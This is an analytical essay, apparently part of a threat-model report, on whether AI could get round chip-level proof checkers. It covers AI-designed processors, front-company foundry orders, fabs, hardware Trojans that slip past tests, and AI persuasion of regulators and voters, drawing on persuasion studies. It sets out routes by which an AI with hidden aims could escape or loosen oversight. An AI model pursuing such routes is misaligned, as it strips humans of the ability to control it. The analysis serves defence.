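By 2026, AI agents could design a small processor from specification to layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that produced a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The agent wrote the logic, compared the processor's behavior with a reference simulator, and kept revising until the layout was fast enough. The result is about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. The specification had to be very precise. Without a stated limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower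 processor. It also once wrongly reasoned that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit.

Such work no longer needs a company. Hsu (2026) used a $200-a-month AI subscription and an ordinary workstation to turn a written description into a chip layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes.

Two months after the first processor, the same team reported a much larger design in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). They gave their agent about a page of instructions and a published method for compressing a language model's working memory. In 80 hours, the agent designed VerTQ, an accelerator for that method, and fitted it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The team had told the agent to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

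AI can also improve processors that people designed. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on BOOM, an open processor that university teams had developed for more than a decade. In less than a month, without human intervention, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The researchers had already spent many months building the system that ran the agents and kept them from cheating on the tests.

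The table compares these designs with some that have reached a factory. A name such as "7 nm" identifies a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means smaller, more efficient transistors.

| Design | Size | Human help | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor's processor | 0.0028 mm² without its caches, in an academic model of a 7 nm process | A precise specification and a reference simulator | None reported |
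| VerTQ | About 5.7 mm² at 16 nm (estimate) | A page of instructions and the published method | None reported; FPGA layout only |
| Improved BOOM | 4.75 mm² at 16 nm before the agents enlarged it | A mature starting design | No; tested on FPGAs |
| Eleven designs from a student league | 0.04 and 0.15 mm² for the two best, at 130 nm | Students directed the AI; mentors and engineers finished nine of the designs | Submitted to a factory |
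| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Close to the largest a factory can print, about 850 mm², at 3 nm | Engineering teams at OpenAI and Broadcom | Yes |

An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon, about 290,000 times the area of Design Conductor's processor. That ratio exaggerates how much harder an H100 is to design, because the chip repeats the same processing unit 132 times. The harder parts are the connections to memory and to other chips, the power supply, and testing the whole design.

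The student designs come from *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), which states that the AI did not design a correct chip by itself. Students used it to write and revise circuits, and used conventional tools to check whether each revision was acceptable. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (Krupp, Venn and Wehn, 2026) reports that 18 high-school students working this way produced eight simple designs ready for a 130 nm factory in 90 minutes.

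Few AI-designed circuits have a track record in daily use. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) presents one that does, and finds that earlier projects stopped at simulations or demonstration chips. One of those projects is China's QiMeng, whose first automatically designed processor had about four million logic gates and was manufactured on a 65 nm process in 2021. *QiMeng* (2025) lists guaranteeing correctness as one of the four main obstacles to further progress.

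Benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 support that view. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 33 tasks that run from a specification to a physical layout. Only 25% of the digital designs and 35% of the analog ones met all the requirements. The best agent scored 16.6% on a benchmark from NVIDIA and the start-up ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

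*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more relevant task, building hardware that runs a small language model. The two best agents scored about 25 out of 100. When the researchers retested 69 designs that had passed every check, 45 failed on new inputs or under new conditions.

An AI that can keep trying can discard failed designs, so a 25% success rate would not stop it. Undetected failures are more expensive. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2 nm chip costs more than $30 million. If only 24 of every 69 designs that seemed correct really were, an attacker would spend about $86 million on masks for each working design and wait months for every attempt. Some faults are cheaper to fix because software can work around them or only a few masks need replacing.

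OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best example of what AI contributes to a chip that has to compete. OpenAI (2026) credits its own models with speeding up parts of a design process that took nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to the finished design, which is still very fast. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) adds that AI shortened the testing cycles and improved the arithmetic circuits. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and TSMC manufactured the chip on its 3 nm process (TechInsights, *OpenAI Jalapeño*).

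Current frontier AI therefore cannot yet design a competitive accelerator alone, but it can make a small team of engineers much more productive. Expert-level AI could probably do the whole job, since human specialists at many companies already do. The tools are improving fast. Synopsys planned to release seven design agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). A start-up's agents have also designed a new kind of processor, Frostbite, though it has been tested only before manufacture (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*).

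### Ordering chips from someone else's factory

An attacker with a good design can pay a foundry to make the chips. As of late 2026, no law requires AI chips to contain a checker, so any company can order chips without one. The rest of this section assumes such a law exists.

AI could make small orders affordable for groups that could not otherwise justify their own chip. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge chip costs more than $400 million to bring to market and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. Spread over 10,000 chips, $400 million is $40,000 each before manufacturing, more than the $30,000 assumed earlier for a finished H100. If masks cost $30 million and AI removed 90% of the other $370 million, the total would fall to $67 million, or $6,700 a chip.

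It would still need the foundry's cooperation from an early stage. To lay out a chip, designers need the foundry's process design kit, which describes the transistors and the rules for placing them. Secrecy agreements barred Cui and colleagues from showing their agents any advanced kit, so the agents worked with an open 130 nm kit. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* that TSMC is now packaging its own expertise for design agents. That will help approved customers and, indirectly, anyone who can impersonate one.

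At least one customer seems to have done so on a large scale. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC is not allowed to supply, and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC traced it to an order from another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, and stopped deliveries. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. Reuters later cited a RAND researcher's estimate that TSMC had made almost three million chips of the same design.

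That order succeeded by the *T* < *D* measure, because the factory delivered before anyone noticed. It required a believable company, a lot of money and a design that people had already finished. An expert-level AI with the same resources could probably manage the correspondence and the engineering, but it would still need people to sign contracts and receive the goods. After the Sophgo case, foundries have good reason to examine large orders more carefully, and a processor with thousands of multipliers and fast memory connections is hard to pass off as a chip for a household appliance.

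### What it takes to build and run a factory

If no foundry would cooperate, the attacker would need its own factory, and a leading-edge one costs about $20 billion. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. TSMC had decades of experience, the support of two governments and all the equipment it wanted, but still fell behind schedule and had to fly in technicians from Taiwan.

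The hardest machine to replace is the one that uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines in commercial use. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. It then directs the light with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make well enough. A machine costs around $200 million, weighs about 180 tonnes and contains about 100,000 parts. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. It had a prototype in 2001, but chip makers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019.

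Modern chip factories still need people to install the machines, clean them, replace worn parts and work out why a batch has failed. Companies such as ASML also keep their own engineers at customers' sites. Robots on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) from one machine to the next, and software decides the order. A wafer may spend three months in the factory without anyone touching it.

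Fully autonomous fabrication would therefore require robots that can repair machines designed for human hands, as well as better scheduling software. If the factory had to survive a boycott, other robots would have to make spare parts, ultrapure chemicals and eventually new lithography machines. An AI with such a factory would no longer depend on thousands of employees, any of whom might reveal its plans, and no government could stop it by cutting off supplies. As of late 2026, no factory comes close to this. An AI could be superhuman at chip design and still be unable to run such a factory, because the missing abilities are mostly physical.

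### China's programme as a benchmark

China has spent more than a decade trying to make advanced chips without foreign help, and its effort is the best available evidence of what thousands of human experts can do with state backing. The government's main investment fund raised almost $100 billion in total in 2014, 2019 and 2024, and local governments and companies have spent a good deal more.

The Chinese foundry SMIC has made impressive progress, but it has relied on imported machines and remained about five years behind TSMC. TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018, and a Huawei phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor went on sale in 2023. TSMC reached 5 nm in 2020, and TechInsights identified a roughly comparable but less dense SMIC process in a phone from late 2025.

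EUV has taken longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Organisation-scale AI resembles this programme in the number of experts but has none of its laboratories, factories or police protection. It might think faster. Suppose that an effort takes *T*₀ years, that a share *p* of the time goes on physical work such as building machines and waiting for test wafers, and that AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The new time is:

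*T* = *T*₀ × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

With *T*₀ = 12 years, *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the effort takes 6.6 years, and even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce that to 6. Nobody has measured *p*, and a very capable AI might lower it by planning fewer and better experiments. But the formula shows why an AI's skill at design is a poor guide to how soon it could have its own factory.

China's experience should also worry defenders, because it shows that a chip programme can be years behind and still produce a lot of computing power. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time had, on paper, roughly 80% of an H100's speed, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s, slightly more than the 145,000 needed for a training run like Grok 4's. However, some of Huawei's chips probably contained silicon from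 TSMC.

### How many older chips replace a modern one

An attacker who cannot get EUV machines can use more chips made with an older process. As a rough comparison of NVIDIA's chips, the table shows the H100's peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic, about 989 trillion operations a second, divided by the peak speed of each earlier chip.

| Chip | Process | Chips to match one H100 | Power they draw |
|---|---|---|---|
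| H100 (2022) | 4 nm class, with EUV | 1 | 0.7 kW |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm, without EUV | 3.2 | 1.3 kW |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm, without EUV | 7.9 | 2.4 kW |
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm, without EUV | 47 | 14 kW |

The last two rows show most clearly that good design can make up for much of what an old factory lacks. TSMC's 12 nm process was a modest refinement of its 16 nm process, yet the V100 was six times as fast as the P100 at this arithmetic and drew the same power. Most of the gain came from new circuits for multiplying matrices. Design is also the part of chipmaking that AI does best.

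Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, supports the same conclusion. It used a 28 nm process, which factories in many countries can match. About 22 of these chips would equal an H100's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and together draw 1.6 kilowatts. But the chip could not train models, only run them, and it read its memory about a hundred times more slowly than an H100. A large language model spends much of its time reading memory, so replacing one H100 might take 100 of these chips. Stacked memory would close much of the gap in memory speed, but three companies make nearly all of it.

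Repeating the Grok 4 run on chips like the V100 would take about 1.15 million chips and 340 megawatts, compared with 145,000 chips and about 100 megawatts using H100s. A 30-centimetre wafer has room for roughly 63 chips the size of a V100. If half of them worked, the attacker would need about 37,000 wafers, which a factory that processes 10,000 a month could finish in under four months. The attacker would need more chips and wafers than this in practice, because splitting the run across more chips wastes more time on exchanging data.

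Running an existing model takes far fewer chips. The 24 H100s that could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro are equivalent to about 190 chips like the V100, which would fill six wafers. Nobody would have these made while used chips are easy to buy. But if governments collected the old chips, a batch that small could go unnoticed in almost any factory's ordinary production.

### How visible the project would be

A leading-edge chip factory would be hard to keep secret. It would take years to build, use as much electricity as a town and need EUV machines whose maker knows where each one is. Ansari cites proposals to verify that a chip factory has shut down by monitoring its electricity supply, and to find undeclared data centres by the heat they give off. Both methods work best on large sites, so they would probably reveal a 340-megawatt data centre full of old-style chips even if the factory that made the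 chips had gone undetected.

Older factories are harder to monitor because there are many of them, they make chips for cars and televisions, and dealers sell used machines. Inspectors can see that such a factory is running, but not which pattern is on the wafers. A hidden order in a legitimate factory is therefore more likely than a hidden factory.

| Route | Lowest level likely to succeed | Main obstacle |
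|---|---|---|
| Order chips under a false description | Expert-level AI with money and a front company | The foundry's checks on its customers |
| Set up an older-process factory | Organisation-scale AI with a friendly government or thousands of employees | Machines, staff and several years in plain view |
| Build a leading-edge factory and its EUV machines | Superhuman AI in several branches of engineering, with capable robots or a state's workforce | Physical work that thinking cannot shorten |

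The second and third routes make sense for a state that intends to leave a treaty, or for an AI that already controls a large workforce. An AI that needed only a few hundred chips would not choose them.

### A flaw planted before manufacture

An attacker skilled in chip design could weaken the checker in everyone else's chips rather than make chips without one. Engineers call a deliberate flaw in a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan, and the slowly charging back door that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is an example. Such a flaw affects every chip of that design, and no firmware update can remove it.

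The attacker needs access to the design files, the design software, a ready-made circuit block that the designers buy, or the masks. AI agents increasingly have such access already because chip companies use them to write and revise circuits, whereas human spies have to gain it.

Ordinary testing may not catch a deliberately planted flaw. In the AIChipBench study, 148 designs passed every test that the agents could see and then failed the final tests. Some of the faults found later lay only in stored data, so the chip's outputs looked correct throughout the test. These faults were accidental, and a flaw designed to stay hidden should be harder to find. An AI would probably need expert-level skill in hardware security to plant one that also survives expert review. Cui and colleagues kept their final tests where the agents could neither see nor change them, a sensible rule for any design work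 by an untrusted AI.

Defenders have three main tools, and each covers a different stage:

- **Audits of the design.** Reviewers, or a formal proof, can check the circuits against the specification. A proof about logic will miss a flaw that depends on electrical behavior, such as a slowly charging component.
- **Imaging of finished chips.** Comparing a sample with the approved layout reveals changes made at the factory, but not a flaw that the layout already contains.
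- **Open designs.** If anyone may read the design, a saboteur has to fool every reader. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as a basis for the guarantee processor.

There is some evidence that imaging can detect tampering. In 2023, researchers from Bochum in Germany compared images of four chips with layouts they had altered in 40 places to imitate tampering. They found 37 of the differences. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, a 28 nm one, and current AI chips have much finer circuits.

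A proof checker needs little speed, so a cautious designer could put it on a separate chip, made with a process old enough that laboratories can inspect the whole chip. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be harder to build this way because it also has to encrypt very fast data links. Tegmark and Omohundro would add protected manufacturing and a record of each chip's history after it leaves the factory. They also want "Design for Transparency", meaning hardware built so that available sensors are guaranteed to detect dangerous changes. Nobody has demonstrated that guarantee for a modern chip.

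### Putting the checker in the factory

Supporters propose to control new chips by restricting the machines that make them. In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism example, chip factories would sell only GPUs with provable safety checks. They list a "GPU creator", along with DNA synthesisers and military drones, among the devices that provable contracts should protect. They add that controlling chip production could limit how fast frontier AI advances.

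A lithography machine might print a layout only after verifying a proof that every path from the chip's arithmetic circuits to the outside world goes through a checker. This is a claim about wiring, so it is much better suited to proof than "this DNA is harmless". A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let chip companies prove it without revealing their layouts.

The rule would also have to define an AI chip, which is harder. The United States adopted a simple definition in a January 2025 rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless an approved company vouches that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A V100 has 21 billion, so a customer could stay under that limit and compensate by using more chips. A lower limit would catch processors for ordinary computers and phones.

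FPGAs are another gap, though a small one for now, because their function is set after they leave the factory. The reference design in the AIChipBench study ran a model with 0.8 billion weights on a large FPGA at four tokens (word fragments) a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 4,000 times as many weights.

For leading-edge chips, the scheme could start with ASML alone. It could build the gate into new EUV machines and add it to existing ones during maintenance, which their owners can't easily do without. Older lithography machines come from ASML, Nikon and Canon. Thousands are in use, some have changed hands several times, and China is developing its own. The A100 and V100 were made on these older machines, so a gate on EUV alone would leave out factories that can make usable AI chips.

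Every country with such factories would have to take part. Countries with factories at 16 nm or better include Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Ireland and Israel. Each would have to pass the law, admit inspectors to check that nobody had removed the gates, and accept that other countries had a say in what its factories are allowed to make. Countries with only 28 nm factories would also have to join if those factories could make chips for running dangerous models.

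Ansari warns that time is limited because the plan depends on a few companies dominating chip production, and their dominance is weakening as governments pay for their own factories. The checkers that a factory gate would screen for could take up to eight years to develop and spread. China's target date for its first EUV chips falls within that period. A country that makes its own lithography machines can decide whether they check anything, and can sell the chips abroad.

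## Persuading those who set and change the rules

The rules that checkers enforce will need updating as scientists discover new pathogens, testers find loopholes and laws change. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people make these updates through meta-contracts. The people whose agreement satisfies a meta-contract are a layer of the system, because an AI that persuades them can get a forbidden program running without attacking any device.

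### A lawful change breaks no proof

Suppose a meta-contract lets an international council change the specification for AI chips by a two-thirds vote. Each chip checks that the votes are genuine and that there are enough of them. If the council votes to drop a limit, every chip installs the weaker specification and keeps checking proofs correctly. The chips therefore guarantee only that programs follow the council's current specification.

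When an AI persuades council members to change the rules, they know what they are approving and believe it is right, unlike a key holder tricked into signing a disguised update. Secure screens and sealed signing devices therefore don't help. The defenders may also have nothing to detect, since lobbying is legal and an argument looks much the same whether or not the AI behind it has a hidden aim.

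Several groups could weaken the rules, and an AI would have to approach each of them differently.

| Group | What it can change | How an AI might influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and standards bodies | The wording of specifications, lists and thresholds | Technical arguments, draft text, replies to consultations |
| Legislators | The law that requires checkers, and the budget for inspectors | Briefings, lobbying, campaigns in their districts |
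| Treaty partners | The common minimum rules, and their own membership | Evidence, true or false, that another country is cheating |
| Voters | Who holds office, and the result of any referendum | Conversations with millions of people |

Tegmark and Omohundro's top-level meta-contract, which would encode basic human values, could stop all these groups from making certain changes. But a value as broad as "avoid harm" is as hard to specify there as in any other rule, and somebody still has to decide whether the meta-contract itself can be changed.

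### Easy to amend, or impossible to correct

Making the rules permanent would leave nobody for an AI to persuade, but it would also make every mistake permanent. Smart contracts, the blockchain programs on which provable contracts are modelled, have already had this problem. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum network. An attacker used a flaw in the code to move about a third of the money, and the contract offered no quick way to correct the flaw. Most of the network's users then switched to a new version of the blockchain that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old one. The majority got around a contract that nobody could amend by replacing the system it ran on, and people could get around a permanent chip rule in the same way by building new chips.

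National constitutions can usually be changed, but with difficulty. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The national ban on alcohol was adopted this way, took effect in 1920 and lasted until 1933. If a laboratory checker were wrongly blocking a vaccine, thirteen years would be far too long to wait for a rule change.

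A sensible compromise is to make a few narrow, well-understood prohibitions very hard to change and leave the details to a faster procedure. But the details can matter as much as the prohibitions. A regulator who raises the threshold at which a chip counts as an AI chip may exempt more computing power than a legislature that repeals a section of the law.

### What would count as superhuman persuasion

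Superhuman persuasion is defined here as the ability to move informed, warned people further than the best human persuaders can, on matters where those people have something to lose. This is easier to test than the common usage, which means something like mind control and makes it hard to say whether an AI has the ability. A test would recruit people who know the subject, tell them that an AI with its own aims will try to change their minds, and ask them to give up something they value. Skilled human persuaders would get the same task and the same amount of time.

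All of these conditions matter for the people who govern proof-checking hardware. Regulators know the subject and have advisers, and everyone involved would know that AI systems may want looser rules. An official who gives up a safeguard also risks their career, and possibly a catastrophe. No published experiment meets all the conditions, but several meet some.

### Experiments on political opinions

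Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

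The average persuasive set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Models did best when told to use facts and evidence, and worse with methods that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

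Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were broadly accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups almost 30% were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments on real election campaigns: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. According to Scientific American, a few rounds of conversation with an AI shifted Americans' preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and those of Canadians and Poles by more. Even the American shift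 is larger than political advertisements usually produce. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study partly meets the condition about warning.

People probably change their minds less about presidential candidates because they have already thought about them. Few voters have a firm opinion about rules for AI chips, such as which circuits a factory may print, so a campaign could shift public opinion on those rules more easily than on a famous politician. The officials who write the rules should be harder to persuade than voters.

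### AI against the best human persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), an early study, compared how well Claude Sonnet 3.5 and paid human persuaders could steer quiz takers towards particular answers. The AI was more persuasive, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

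| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies did reliably better than the AI. Its advantage came from speed. The AI answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at a debater's pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

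That result suggests that a council could reduce the risk fairly easily by limiting the length of submissions, taking evidence in writing well before a vote, and giving its staff time to check each claim. The AI might then be only as persuasive as a world-class debater, though that is still a considerable ability when thousands of copies can use it at once.

In the same study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address in one experiment, and 19.7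 points more likely in a second. The most effective strategy in the second experiment raised signing by 23.7 points. The set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. An AI that wanted looser rules might therefore get further by mobilising industries and voters who already dislike the rules than by converting people who support them.

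Current frontier AI is thus already superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in short text conversations. But giving up a safeguard is a much bigger step than losing a pound or signing a petition, and the participants were members of the public, not officials with advisers and a public record to defend.

### Warnings, everyday use and fading effects

Warnings reduce AI persuasion but don't eliminate it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. This cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would argue, in addition to the warning, made no clear further difference. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models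 reduces persuasive abilities*, a message that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party cut persuasion by 28%. Participants who saw this message also wrote more and argued back more.

Knowledge of the issue also gives some protection. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were ordinary participants, so the difference is weak evidence of how specialists would respond.

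Outside a paid experiment, an AI first has to get people to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

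The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical ballot. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The subject never came up for 40% of the people in the quiet group, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This is a serious obstacle for an AI trying to change a chip rule by persuading voters, but a smaller one with regulators, whose job is to discuss the rule and read what people send them about it.

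The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Would it defeat any system that people govern?

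If people can change the rules, an AI that could persuade anyone of anything could get any rule adopted, however good the hardware is. Some set of people must have enough authority to change the rules by agreeing, and the AI could persuade all of them. This argument is valid, and no proof about the hardware can refute it. Its weak point is the assumption that an AI could persuade anyone of anything, which takes much more than the ability to beat human persuaders.

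Persuasion may have diminishing returns. In the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. Better training after the first stage matters more, as two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. But all these results come from short conversations, so we can't use them to set a limit on how persuasive an AI could be if it advised a minister every day for three years, was usually right, and then asked for one bad decision.

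A second response is to give decision-makers rival advisers. If one AI argues for loosening a rule, another can search for errors in its case. This should work well for claims that someone can check, and it is badly needed, because participants in the 2026 comparison with human experts could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use the best models, power may pass to the companies that decide what those models argue for. Two advisers built on the same model may also share its aims or blind spots. The rivals should come from different developers, and at least one should be rewarded for finding faults.

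Delaying a final decision gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. Suppose 30% of voters favour dropping a safeguard, and a campaign holds one persuasive conversation with every voter. If this had the same effect as the open conversation about basic income, support would rise to 51%, just enough for a simple majority. If only 14% of that shift remained several months later, as in the comparison with human experts, support in a second vote would fall to about 33%.

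The AI could also hold repeated conversations with the same person. If each month's conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Nobody has tested whether repeated open conversations add up in this way. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth in the effect of quiet persuasion, but few of those conversations mentioned the subject.

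Voting rules can raise the requirement much further. In the example, a two-thirds majority would need a shift of 37 points, more than any of these experiments produced on average. If the rules require that majority in each of several countries, plus the consent of regulators and courts, the AI must persuade groups with different interests. As with the quorum of key holders, the protection depends on the groups being independent. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, so legislators, their staff and their voters may all be getting advice from the same few models.

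On this evidence, current frontier AI could tip a close vote on an obscure rule if somebody gave it enough access to the voters. Organisation-scale AI could also produce research, run front groups and personally brief every member of a legislature. An AI would probably have to be superhuman at persuasion, under the strict definition, to win repeated two-thirds votes among well-advised officials in many countries against their own interests. It is unknown whether anything could do this.

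### Loosening the rules without any persuasion

People have often weakened safeguards without AI encouragement. In 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, had lobbied for the change. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with roughly $200 billion in assets, and a Federal Reserve review found that the looser approach had impeded effective supervision.

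Rules for AI chips would face similar pressure from companies whose useful programs have no proof, and from investors who see foreign rivals running those programs freely. Years without an accident might increase that pressure, since voters see little evidence that they need a safeguard when it works. A legislature can weaken the rule without repealing it by raising a threshold, granting exemptions, or no longer paying for inspectors.

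Military pressure can act faster. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Their governments had supported the ban for years but changed their minds because they feared an invasion. The treaty allows members to leave six months after giving notice, so they broke no rule.

Withdrawal also undermines the reply that relies on many independent groups. Changing a common rule may need every member's consent, but a single government can decide to leave the treaty. Suppose seven countries have factories that can make advanced chips, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of leaving. The chance that at least one leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. Adding members raises this chance, even though it makes amendments harder to pass, and one departure may lead others to follow.

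An AI that wanted looser rules might therefore do best to wait, or to add to existing pressure to loosen them. It could make itself so useful that every restriction would seem to sacrifice a lot, but an AI with no hidden aims would also make itself that useful.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should voluntarily give up some decisions. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. They argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than human decision-makers do.

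Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

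Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it was extremely common for AI safety researchers to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk repeated an old prediction that people will end up like pet Labradors.

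Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it often desirable to let AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier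 remarks.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all say publicly that people should keep the final authority, but they don't say how much work officials can delegate before that authority becomes a formality. Drafting a specification, searching it for loopholes and summarising the public's comments are tasks in Amodei's sense, and AI may already do some of them better than a regulator's staff. An official who delegates all of them may have no independent basis for rejecting the result. A meta-contract could require that every vote come from a person, but it could not check whether that person had merely followed an AI's recommendation.
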